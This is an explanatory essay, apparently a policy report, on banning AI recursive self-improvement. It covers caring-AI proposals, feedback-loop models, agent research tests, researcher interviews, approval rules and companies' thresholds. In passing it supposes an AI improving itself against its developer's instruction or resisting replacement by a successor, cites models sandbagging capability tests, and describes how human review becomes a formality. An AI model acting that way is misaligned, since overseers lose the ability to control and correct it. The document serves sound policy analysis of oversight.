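Patel said in the interview that there could be trillions and eventually quadrillions of AIs, so people would be a very small fraction of sentient beings. Care for sentient life might therefore be the wrong criterion, he said, if the goal is some kind of human control over the future.

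With 8 billion people and a trillion sentient AIs, people would make up about 0.8% of the total. With a quadrillion AIs, the share would be about 0.0008%. These figures count each AI as one being and leave out animals. They measure people's importance to the AI only if it gives every being equal weight and adds up the weights. People would have half of the total weight only if each person counted as much as 125 AIs in the first case and 125,000 in the second.

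Sutskever conceded the point, but he still thought that the aim had merit and that companies should consider it. If AIs are not sentient, Patel's objection is much weaker, though farmed and wild animals would still far outnumber people.

Even a tiny share of resources could be a lot for people. If AIs learned to use all of the Sun's energy and divided it equally among a quadrillion AIs and 8 billion people, people's share would be more than 10,000 times the sunlight that now reaches the Earth. The danger comes when people and AIs want the same resource. If a trillion AIs would each benefit slightly from covering farmland with data centres, an AI that adds up benefits might decide that the farmers should move.

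A good doctor won't kill one patient to give organs to five others. An AI that cares about sentient life could likewise refuse to take any person's life or home, however many others would gain, instead of just adding up benefits and harms. This would protect people much better than giving all sentient beings equal weight. But a developer would have to build in these limits as well as the care, and Sutskever's phrase doesn't include them.

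He did warn against a powerful system that pursues such an aim single-mindedly. He gave no examples, but an AI whose overriding goal was to reduce suffering might immediately close every factory farm, whatever people wanted to eat. It might conclude that wild animals suffer more than they enjoy life, and clear their habitats. It might prevent human births in places where life is hard. An AI that also gave some weight to people's wishes would probably still try to end factory farming. Such a system could leave people safe and comfortable while overruling them on things they care about.

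### Whose wishes should count

In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed a human-centred aim for a superintelligence, which he called coherent extrapolated volition. The superintelligence would do what people would agree they wanted if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. It would extrapolate the wishes only of people alive now.

The philosopher Adrià Moret thinks this restriction is unjust. He compares it to extrapolating only the wishes of men, or only those of the chief executive whose company built the AI. Everyone else would be safe only to the extent that those chosen cared about them. He would include all sentient beings directly, both animals and any future digital minds. As with humans, the AI would model what a squirrel would want if it could understand and reflect.

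Moret's main worry is suffering on an astronomical scale. Digital minds might be very easy to copy, and a civilisation could run enormous numbers of miserable ones in simulations without caring about their interests or even noticing their misery. If the AI took these minds' wishes into account, it would have a strong reason to stop such simulations.

Defenders of the human-centred aim reply that extrapolated human values would already include animals and digital minds if they ought to count. If people would care about pigs after learning more and thinking longer, an AI that acted on those wishes would protect pigs. If people still wouldn't care, it is hard to see why a few programmers should have the right to decide otherwise for everyone. Yudkowsky also worries that animals' wishes are so unlike ours that including them could lead to results we would hate.

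Moret answers that nobody can be sure what people would want after reflection, and that the history of farming is a reason for doubt. This is a fair point, because the human-centred aim makes the welfare of every other sentient being depend on a guess about human nature.

But his alternative doesn't protect people from being outnumbered, as in Patel's arithmetic. Moret recognizes that an AI might create a huge number of easily satisfied minds whose wishes would outweigh everybody else's. He proposes counting only the beings who already exist at any given time, so they would decide which minds came next. That would help at the start, but each new mind would count once it existed. After the first trillion, people would be less than 1% of those deciding about the next trillion.

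Moret isn't sure that anyone should try his proposal. A system built to value digital minds might create vast numbers of them and then, because of a small error, fail to detect their suffering. An attempt to include animals could also provoke a backlash that left them worse off.

A mixed aim looks safer for people than Sutskever's proposal and fairer to other beings than Yudkowsky's. It would guarantee people certain protections and also give direct weight to the interests of anything else that can suffer. Sutskever left room for such a combination. Someone would still have to decide what the protections are and which should give way in a conflict.

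### Caring about other minds is not a reason to hurry

Some people think it wouldn't matter much if AI replaced humanity. The AI researcher Richard Sutton has asked whether it would be "so bad" if AIs took over and killed everyone, and called it arrogant to think the human form should last forever. Someone who cares about all minds equally might then want superintelligence as soon as possible, since it could fill the universe with minds.

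Yudkowsky and Soares reject this in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, another page on their book's website. They say they care about minds of every kind, including ones that run on transistors and have values nothing like ours. They even want humanity to build superintelligence someday. But they think one built in a hurry might not be sentient, and even a sentient one probably wouldn't want to create other flourishing minds. Soares imagines an AI that kills everyone and fills galaxies with elaborate puppet shows that nobody is left to watch. People who love strange new minds have as much reason as anyone to hate that outcome.

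They also argue that tolerance is a poor reason to give another mind unlimited power, because most possible minds don't value variety. Such a mind might use its power to prevent any other civilisation from arising. They would therefore stop work on superintelligence for the foreseeable future, which they think is best both for people alive now and for any minds that come later.

This conclusion depends on their prediction about what a rushed superintelligence would want, which the page mostly states without defending. Sutskever would presumably agree that an uncaring superintelligence would be terrible, since he wants to build a caring one. Unlike them, he hopes that care might emerge from an efficient way of modelling others. If it did, the puppet shows would be less likely. The evidence from brains and language models gives this hope little support so far, so anyone who shares his aim has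 good reason to test the idea thoroughly before building anything powerful.

### Whether a caring AI would refuse to improve other AIs

Care for sentient life wouldn't determine whether an AI would agree to help improve AI. A caring AI might welcome the work for the good a successor could do, or refuse it as too dangerous. If it believed that a careless rival was about to build something more powerful, it might decide to improve itself even when its developer had told it not to. It might also have reasons of its own, such as not wanting a successor to replace it.

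The answer would depend largely on whether the AI could check a successor's values, which researchers can't yet do reliably for current models. Whatever else the AI cared about, a developer that wanted it to stay out of AI research would have to train it to do so or keep it away from the work.

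## Whether the feedback loop is strong enough to need preventing

A developer that kept its models away from AI research would make progress much more slowly. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much each improvement in AI adds to the next. If the gains shrink from round to round, progress still depends mainly on people and chips, and AI just makes it somewhat faster. If the gains grow, AI could improve faster than anyone can test it, as supporters of a ban fear.

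I. J. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines. Sceptics often point to limits on hardware, according to Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) argues that even full automation might not be enough for an explosion, because new ideas may become harder to find or some other input may run short.

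### What makes a loop compound or fade

Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration as progress that keeps getting faster even if the developer adds no staff and no computing power. In a simplified form of their model, this happens when

*r* × *u* × *c* > 1

The three symbols describe one trip around the loop, from better algorithms to better models to more research:

- *r* is the return to research, meaning how much more efficient algorithms become when research effort rises. Algorithms are twice as efficient if they need half the compute to train an equally capable model. As Ho and Whitfill (2025) explain in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, *r* is 1 if doubling the research input doubles efficiency, and 2 if it quadruples efficiency.
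- *c* is how much better algorithms raise a model's capability, measured in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. It is the number of points gained when efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.7 (the mathematical constant *e*).
- *u* is the proportional rise in research effort when a developer starts using a model that scores one point higher. If effort rises by 9%, *u* is 0.09. Research effort includes the work of people and AI agents and the compute they use for experiments.

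Cunningham and colleagues estimate that *r* is about 1 and *c* about 6.5, so doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7.

If *u* is 0.09, the product is about 0.59, which is below 1. If researchers double the efficiency of their algorithms, the better model raises research effort by about 50%, which in time raises efficiency by another 50%. The next round adds about 27% and the one after that 15%. Together with the original doubling, all the rounds raise efficiency about 5.3-fold, and then the gains stop. To keep the same pace, the developer has to add more people or chips.

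Now suppose *u* is 0.20, which makes the product 1.3. The same doubling leads to a further gain of about 2.5-fold, then 3.2-fold, then 4.6-fold. Each gain is larger than the last, even without more staff or chips.

A feedback loop that fades can still matter a lot, since a fivefold gain is much more than a doubling. Genewein and colleagues explain that if the growth rate keeps rising as AI improves, growth can be hyperbolic, which mathematically reaches infinity in a finite time. Real systems hit limits long before that, so growth slows and the curve becomes S-shaped. Nobody knows at what point AI research would slow down in this way.

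### Compute, waiting, harder ideas and human review

Researchers need chips to test their ideas. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest went to experiments. If AI agents produce a hundred times as many ideas but share the same chips, most of the ideas will have to wait to be tested. Agents might make up for this by choosing better experiments. Two researchers used changes in the relative prices of labour and compute to estimate how far one can replace the other, but the results were inconclusive.

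Some better algorithms also help only in very large training runs. In an extreme case, a model's capability equals its training compute multiplied by either that compute or the efficiency of its algorithms, whichever is smaller. With compute fixed at 2, raising efficiency from 1 to 2 doubles capability from 2 to 4, but raising it to 8 adds nothing more. The developer would then have to buy more chips to benefit from the better algorithms. Past algorithmic improvements do seem to have helped most at large scale. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that developers may have found algorithms of this kind because their compute kept growing, and might have found others if it hadn't.

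A company can use the revenue from better AI to buy more chips, which adds a second, slower loop through the economy. Chips need data centres, though, and local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

Other research can't go faster however many agents work on it. An experiment that needs the result of a three-month training run has to wait three months. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) calculates how such delays limit growth, using a reproduction number like the one used for epidemics. The number is above 1 when an improvement leads to a bigger improvement in the next cycle. By his formula, if the number were 1.5 and an improvement took six months to start speeding up research, an extra gain would need at least ten months to double, no matter how much work the agents did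 in between.

AI may also speed up only part of the work. Suppose training a model takes two kinds of computation, each using half the compute. If AI makes one of them need almost no compute and nobody improves the other, the total compute needed falls by about half and then stops falling. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most with work whose results take few resources to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and least with designing new kinds of network.

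Ideas tend to become harder to find. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, companies have needed more and more research to keep progressing at the same rate. AI developers may already have taken the easy gains. If a program uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, for example, nobody can make it more than twice as fast on that chip. A new type of model could open up new ideas, so a loop might speed up, slow down and speed up again.

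Human review slows the loop because an improvement can't affect the next model until somebody approves it. In Burtsev's model, the reproduction number is the potential gain from better AI, multiplied by the share of that gain that survives testing and review, and divided by the rate at which research gets harder. The loop compounds only if this number is above 1. One of his scenarios starts with a potential gain of 3, a share of 50% and a difficulty of 2, which gives 0.75, so the loop fades. If a company cleared its review backlog, and this raised the share to 80% without changing anything else, the number would be 1.2 and the loop would compound.

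Burtsev simulated several strengths of feedback. He calibrated the no-feedback case so that human-level AI would arrive in 2050, roughly in line with expert surveys.

| Scenario | Years until human-level AI | Further years until superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 24 | 72 |
| Feedback always below 1 | 21 | 53 |
| Feedback briefly above 1 | 13 | 12 |
| Stronger feedback | 8 | 2.7 |
| Strongest feedback | 4.5 | 0.45 |

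Burtsev chose the strength of the feedback and the positions of both milestones to show how the model behaves. Nobody has measured them, so these results aren't forecasts, but the pattern is useful. In the model, stronger feedback brings human-level AI forward, but it shortens the period after that far more, from decades to about five months, which is when people would most need time to test what they had built.

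### How strong the loop is now

With their estimates for *r* and *c*, Cunningham and colleagues find that the loop sustains itself if each extra ECI point raises research effort by about 15%. They then roughly estimate the actual increase. When Anthropic launched Claude Code in February 2025, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster, and an influential study that July found that it slowed experienced programmers down. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Claude's ECI score rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the 15% threshold, so the loop would be fading.

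This is a sensible way to start, but the result depends heavily on weak numbers. Staff reported the fourfold gain themselves, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. It also concerns a different model from the one that supplies the 16 points. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain over the same 16 points would be only about 4% per point.

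Even a real fourfold gain in people's productivity wouldn't quadruple research effort, because research also needs compute. According to another estimate in the paper, staff pay has made up about a third of the cost of developing frontier models. If labour counts for a third of research effort, quadrupling labour multiplies the total by about 1.6, an increase of 3% per point.

Other changes to the assumptions suggest a stronger loop. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but they also cite an estimate of tenfold for the whole process of building a model. If they used that figure and kept everything else the same, *r* would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7% per point, so 9% would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration but 3% still wouldn't be.

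The average may also hide a recent increase. If all of the fourfold gain came in the last 8 of the 16 points, the recent figure would be about 19% per point, above the original threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point is growing, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. The loop was probably fading in mid-2026, though by an unknown margin.

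OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. The company evidently finds these models valuable. But this growth is also a large increase in research effort, and if algorithms didn't improve correspondingly faster, the return on research effort has fallen.

Anthropic's own judgement that summer was similar. The July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, which reports Anthropic's safety tests, states that the model was "not close to substituting for" its research scientists and engineers and didn't cross the company's threshold for dramatic acceleration attributable to AI. But Anthropic set that threshold and judged the result itself, and it later told investors that it might meet the threshold imminently.

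In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd looked for signs of acceleration outside the AI companies in spring 2026. He concluded that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration. One sign he considered was the price of compute. If algorithms were improving quickly while the supply of chips was not growing quickly, each chip would become more useful and its price should rise. He thought prices might be trending up, but this is weak evidence because ordinary customer demand would also raise them.

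Gary Marcus is more dismissive. In *No need to panic about Anthropic's new blog*, he says Anthropic's June essay showed "just faster coding — entirely under human control". He is right that faster coding doesn't establish a compounding loop. But the essay also described agents that designed their own experiments on supervising stronger models, which is more than faster coding.

METR later found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast in October 2026 as a year earlier. This is the best recent evidence of speed, but it doesn't show whether the loop compounds. Anthropic could have sped up because it had more chips and staff, and Burtsev shows that a loop that has just passed 1 can look like ordinary progress for some time. To tell a compounding loop from ordinary progress, researchers would have to measure whether each gain in AI's research ability adds more to the next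 gain than the previous one did.

### Tests of AI doing open-ended research

Models now do very well on research tasks with a clear score. In CORE-Bench, a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce its results. According to Anthropic, AI systems' scores rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly 100% fifteen months later. But the company says public benchmarks can't be used to measure how much AI speeds up AI development. Researchers spend much of their time on questions that nobody has written a scoring program for.

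Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They obtained the research questions behind two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The first question was how the "personas" of language models are structured and how people can control them. The second was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data that no longer resembles what it was built for. An agent couldn't look up the answers because the papers had not yet been published, and people who had spent months on the same questions could judge its work.

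For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model usage, time on graphics chips and full internet access. It could send its drafts to AI reviewers. Members of the original teams then graded its papers as they would conference submissions.

They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One reviewer called the methods "bizarre, and hard to understand". The other objected that the agent had concluded there was no useful signal inside the model after trying a few without success.

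The agents had no such trouble with the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to handle logistics, extend a deadline and ask for clearer writing. Before the test, nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors. Both graders also noted that the agents' first hypotheses resembled the graders' own early ideas.

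The agents lacked judgement about which ideas to keep. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. Both dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests, and they finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance and raised many of the problems the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, whereas a good researcher might have started again.

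Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, and saw nearly all of the same failures. But two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Newer models might also do better, and the researchers plan to test some.

The share of AI development that needs this kind of research matters even more. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much frontier developers depend on it rather than on work to raise a score they have already chosen. Genewein and colleagues attribute most gains in algorithmic efficiency to many small changes, not to a few breakthroughs like the transformer. If so, agents with poor research judgement could still keep the feedback loop going for quite a while. They would be more likely to produce a growth spurt than an open-ended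 explosion, because the small improvements might run out before the agents could find a new direction.

The AI reviewers' results in this test also suggest how agents might improve, because a model that could reliably recognise bad research could supply the reward for training agents to do better research. But both papers were bad, so the test can't show whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

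### What AI researchers expect

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Seven of the researchers worked at frontier developers, four used to work at one, nine were academics, and the others worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. The interviewers found them through personal recommendations, conference workshops and papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement. Field then sorted the answers into themes, and Claude classified some of the participants' positions.

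Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason was that it would make every other AI risk arrive sooner. Seventeen feared that people and institutions wouldn't be able to keep up. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but 16 expressed doubts about explosive growth on technical grounds. At least 11 must therefore have expressed both the worry and the doubts. This is reasonable, since someone can think explosive growth fairly unlikely and still consider it among the worst things that could happen.

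Participants raised compute more often than any other limit, in 11 interviews. Fifteen people distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having the ideas to be harder for AI. Kirgis and colleagues found much the same a year later.

Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. The company researchers have seen more of the recent progress, including unreleased models. But investors reward bold claims, and people who already believe in automated research are more likely to join these companies. Academics described the opposite pressure. One said that a researcher who raises the subject risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

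The participants disagreed about timing. One company researcher was planning on the length of task AI can complete, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, doubling every four months. He expected AI to complete 40-hour tasks after perhaps five more doublings, around spring 2027. By June 2026, METR had already estimated that Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks of at least 16 hours, less than two doublings short of 40.

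Other forecasts also vary. In a METR pilot study from August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance, and forecasters with strong records 8%, that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without human help. These forecasts can all be reasonable, because an AI that can build its successor may still be short of chips, or may build one that is only slightly better.

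The interviews are better evidence of how researchers reason than of how many hold each view. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those who worry about the subject may have been more willing to talk. Nobody independently checked how Field sorted the answers, and some of the counts are hard to reconcile. According to the summary, 17 of the 25 interviewees expected companies to increasingly keep their best research models for internal use, but according to the results section, half of the 20 who took a clear position expected this.

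### What this means for prevention

If the loop is as weak as the mid-2026 estimate suggests, a ban on RSI is less urgent and would achieve less. Progress would depend mostly on chips, data and staff, so a government that wanted to slow AI down would do better to restrict compute. Developers would also lose less from a ban, because AI would be adding less to their research. But a weak loop would give governments time, which they need because Congress hasn't passed any of the 2026 bills and the estimates suggest that each new model may strengthen the loop. It would make sense to use that time to write rules and build the agencies to apply them, even if the strictest rules don't take effect yet.

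A strong loop would make prevention far more valuable and leave much less time for it. It might also bring the dangers before the benefits. Cunningham and colleagues think AI is more likely to accelerate first in "narrow" skills whose results a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics. Hacking is largely such a skill, but testing a drug on patients is not. So AI could enable the hacking Amodei fears well before the cures he hopes for, which weakens the argument that a pause would mainly delay benefits.

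Burtsev's model also suggests which rules would be effective against a strong loop. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a six-month delay, as above, an extra gain takes at least ten months to double. If Anthropic's 14-day wait added its full length to every cycle, doubling would take at least 11 months. Amodei's proposed 90-day wait would make it about 15 months. Either wait would slow the gains, but they would still compound because the reproduction number would remain 1.5.

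To bring the number below 1, a rule has to reduce how much of AI's work reaches the next model. Bengio's ban on fully autonomous RSI could do this if people examined the work and rejected some of it, but it would barely slow the loop if they approved everything within seconds.

A rule for one company may not be enough either. Suppose two developers each have a reproduction number of 0.7, so neither loop compounds by itself. If each also gains 0.4 from the other's published papers, shared tools and former employees, an improvement of 1 at both companies leads to 1.1 at both in the next round. Together they are above the threshold, although an inspector who visited only one might conclude it was safe. This gives some support to Yudkowsky and Soares's idea of restricting publication, though doing so would seriously harm open science. It also means regulators would have to look at the whole industry.

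Governments can't wait for an obvious explosion before acting, because the strength of the loop could pass 1 before anyone noticed unusual progress. But not every burst of progress calls for a ban, since adding chips can speed up progress without a compounding loop. One interview participant, who used to work at a frontier company, said that limits could hold back useful work if set too early and are useless if set too late. Several other participants preferred compulsory reporting to fixed limits for this reason.

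Cunningham and colleagues list what companies could report without revealing much: how quickly their algorithms become more efficient, how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and AI agents, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. With these figures, outsiders could estimate the strength of the loop each year and see whether it was approaching 1. Governments could require this reporting now, whether or not they ban anything, and it would burden the companies far less than a pause.

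## Where a line could be drawn between permitted and forbidden uses

Most of the proposed bans target AI that improves AI on its own, and would still let people build AI with AI's help. Work inside a developer is harder to separate into these two categories. Conitzer asks whether it still counts as recursive self-improvement (RSI) if people carry out some steps and AI speeds up the rest, which he thinks already happens.

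A lawmaker who wanted to ban self-improvement would have to decide about cases like these:

1. An engineer works on software that trains a frontier model. A small, fast AI model suggests the next few lines, and the engineer accepts or rejects them.
2. A researcher designs 40 small training trials. A frontier model, working as an agent, runs them overnight and reports the results.
3. A model writes maths problems for its successor, solves them and grades the solutions. The successor, a new frontier model, trains on the ones that pass. The older model is good at maths but poor at AI research.
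4. An agent that is very good at AI research invents a new training method and tests it in small experiments. A manager signs a form before the company uses the method in a large training run.
5. A model changes its own weights as it works for customers, so it keeps learning after its release.
6. A customer rents access to a frontier model and asks it to train a small one.

As an ordinary user, Conitzer had an AI train a small language model from scratch. He gave it one prompt with almost no detail, asking for the largest model it could train, and the AI did everything else. When he asked for improvements, it tried and tested many, apparently with some success. The resulting model still wasn't very good, probably because he had so little compute.

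A rule on self-improvement should stop AI systems from producing more capable successors faster than people can understand and check them, and should allow other work. By that standard, it should permit the code completion, the overnight trials and the customer's small model. The new training method is the most worrying case because it could speed up the development of every later model. The training data and the model that keeps learning are harder to judge because the danger depends on what people check and what the model learns.

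### Five criteria

The table shows what would happen under each of five criteria if it were the only one in the law. The compute limit comes from Sanders and Casar's bill, and the other limits are illustrative.

| Case | Forbidden if no person approves it | Forbidden if AI does over half the task, in hours or lines | Forbidden if the developer's progress has doubled | Forbidden if the AI scores high on tests of AI research | Forbidden if the training run exceeds 10²⁵ operations |
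|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code completion | Allowed | Forbidden if AI writes most lines | Allowed at first | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Overnight trials | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed at first | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Training data for a successor | Unclear | Forbidden | Allowed at first | Allowed | Forbidden |
| New training method, signed | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed at first | Forbidden | Allowed until the large run |
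| Learning in use | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed at first | Allowed until a new test | Allowed while updates are small |
| Customer's small model | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |
| *Wrongly forbids* | Small models and harmless learning | Most routine work | Progress that came from more chips | Harmless jobs done by able models | Large runs without AI help |
| *Misses* | Signatures from people who don't understand | A single decisive idea from an AI | Dangerous work before it shows results | Faults that weaker models pass on | Discoveries made in small experiments |

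Human approval is closest to what Bengio and Khanna want, but it matters what the person approves. In the overnight trials, the researcher approves a plan and later reads the results, which seems enough. For the training data, someone may approve the software that writes and grades the problems, but nobody reads the millions of solutions. Chen and colleagues warn that such loops can reinforce their own mistakes or produce less and less varied output.

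An approval rule would also forbid harmless changes, such as a dictation app adapting to its user's accent without approval. Lawmakers could exempt small changes, but they would have to decide which changes count as small. According to Chen and colleagues, changes that a model makes to its weights during use last for a session, while changes to the software around it, such as its tools and memory, can accumulate indefinitely. A rule that covered only weights would therefore miss the longer-lasting changes.

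The share of work done by AI depends heavily on what people count. Claude writes more than 80% of Anthropic's merged code but leads only 26% of its research and development, so Anthropic would break a 50% limit on the first count and stay well below it on the second. A company could also get under a limit by giving people more routine work, without making anyone safer. An AI that did 1% of the work on a project might also contribute the idea that made it succeed.

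Many people fear the speed of AI progress, so a limit on speed is appealing. But it would apply to a company's overall pace, so a regulator who found that the pace had doubled wouldn't know which activity to stop, or whether the company had just bought more chips. If AI was the cause, it would also have been speeding up development for some time by then.

A model's ability can be tested before anyone uses it for real work. Amodei prefers such tests to limits on compute, according to Diario TI. He would have a qualified agency block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety, though he proposes no specific levels. Used alone, such a test would stop a very able model from doing even trivial jobs, and it would miss a weaker model that passed undesirable behaviour to its successor through training data. A model might also do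 badly on the test on purpose, which OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, lists as "sandbagging". OpenAI's answer is to find test methods that overcome it, or else to assume a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability.

Compute is the easiest thing to count, but it doesn't show whether people or AI did the research. Sanders and Casar's limit would stop a large training run even if people had written every line of code. The limit would also weaken as algorithms improve. If they become three times as efficient each year, a developer could match a 10²⁵-operation model two years later with about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations, and the limit wouldn't apply.

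A model could also stay under the limit by learning while in use. Suppose each copy uses 10²⁰ operations a day to update itself. One copy would need about 270 years to reach 10²⁵, but 100,000 copies that pooled what they learned would together use that many in a day. Sanders and Casar close part of this gap by also pausing changes to models already above the limit.

### When human approval is more than a formality

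In Conitzer's example, a judge at a bail hearing can legally reject the computer's "high-risk" label, but can't easily see how the system reached it and may be blamed if a released defendant commits a crime. A manager who has to approve a new training method is in a similar position, and refusing may delay an expensive training run.

A reviewer's signature is a meaningful check only if the reviewer could realistically have refused to sign. Reviewers need to understand a change well enough to explain it, and they need time and some evidence that didn't come from the AI that proposed it. If agents propose 200 changes a day and one reviewer works for eight hours, the reviewer has less than two and a half minutes for each change.

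The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Amodei said AI can't yet build its successor without human intervention and understanding. Most of the proposed wordings concern intervention. Understanding is harder to prove, but if the people intervening don't understand what the AI is doing, their intervention may amount to clicking a button.

Approval also works better early, because by the time the manager sees the new training method, the agent has already chosen which experiments to run and which results to report. The manager would have much more control if people had decided beforehand what would count as success and another team had repeated the main experiment.

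An inspector could add faulty changes to the reviewers' queue to check whether they catch mistakes. If they approved 18 out of 20, their review would be mostly a formality. This is a better measure than the ordinary rejection rate, which could be low because the agents' proposals are good. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans.

However, inspectors can plant only the kinds of fault they know how to make. If AI came to reason in ways that people can't follow, as Conitzer fears, reviewers might pass every such test and still approve a disastrous change. A law could require a developer to stop when its reviewers can no longer explain the changes they approve. Because the developer would have an incentive to accept weak explanations, someone outside the company would have to judge them.

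### Safety research and ordinary software

Anthropic draws the line by purpose. It has promised that for 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", it won't use the model for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes this promise and calls it wholly inadequate. He compares it to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Over six generations of models, the waits would add up to only 84 days.

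He objects to the length of the wait, but the wording of the requirement is also a problem. Two researchers could do identical work for different purposes, and only one would have to wait. A model that keeps learning while in use has no clear end to its training, so it is hard to say when its 14 days would start.

Safety research can look almost the same as research on capabilities. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ReSI*, built an automated system that makes other models safer over several rounds. It works like this:

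1. The system attacks a model to find prompts that make it give unsafe answers.
2. It tries out different ways of training the model against those attacks, using small budgets.
3. It runs full training with the most promising methods and adjusts them according to the results.
4. It keeps the version with the largest safety gain, as long as that version still follows instructions and doesn't refuse too many harmless requests. The next round starts from this version.

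On a type of attack that the system hadn't used in training, the average success rate against four models fell from 86% to 31%. But a developer could turn much the same process into capability research by rewarding correct maths answers instead of resistance to attacks. The system would still choose training data, adjust settings, run trials and keep the best version.

Zheng and colleagues kept the search procedure and the tests fixed, so their system could change the model but not what counted as an improvement. An approval rule could draw the line there, allowing automated loops in which people control the test and independently check the final model, but requiring a separate permit for a system that can rewrite its own test. The rule would apply to both safety and capability research, so regulators wouldn't need to guess researchers' motives. It would still allow some automated capability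 research, which supporters of a stricter ban might find unacceptable.

Ordinary software is also hard to classify. A faster way to multiply matrices can help with weather forecasts and video games as well as AI training. When Claude traced the fault that was crashing Anthropic's training jobs, it was doing routine technical support, but it also got the next model finished sooner. A ban on every use that helps AI development would cover most of the work in a modern data centre, but if the ban covered only work "aimed at" capabilities, a company could describe much of its useful preparation as maintenance.

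Regulators could narrow an exemption for safety work by limiting how developers use its results. A developer could use a new model to study alignment during a waiting period, but would have to wait before using the resulting code or data in a more capable model. Regulators could also test whether an exempt project had raised the model's general ability. But they shouldn't automatically punish an increase, because some methods make a model both safer and more useful.

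### The companies' own thresholds

Frontier developers already have policies with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developers promise to strengthen safeguards or halt. Three of these policies set thresholds for AI research, and the thresholds differ in the ability and speed they require.

OpenAI treats self-improvement as one of three severe risks, alongside hacking and biological and chemical weapons, and sets two levels for it. A model reaches "High" if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with their situation in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it is capable of fully automated AI research. OpenAI would recognise this in either of two ways:

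- It has a "superhuman research-scientist agent".
- A model causes a generational improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months. OpenAI's example is a step like the one from its o1 model to o3 in only four weeks.

The High level requires stronger security controls. At the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security. A group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, senior management accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

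OpenAI's requirements at High are weaker for self-improvement than for hacking. For hacking, OpenAI also requires safeguards against misaligned models before it uses a High model widely inside the company. It doesn't list this requirement for self-improvement, even though self-improvement is most likely to happen when a developer uses a model internally.

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that the Critical threshold is too vague. AI already outperforms people at some narrow research tasks, so OpenAI needs to explain what would make a research scientist "superhuman". The framework also doesn't define the safeguards that would allow development to resume. In OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.5, self-improvement was the only one of the three risks with no outside evaluator. This last criticism is strong because OpenAI wants to continue development and also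 decides whether it may.

The speed test avoids some of this vagueness but takes time to give a result. If a new generation arrived every four weeks, three would arrive in 12 weeks. By the time OpenAI could show that the faster pace had lasted, it might have models well beyond the one that first caused the acceleration.

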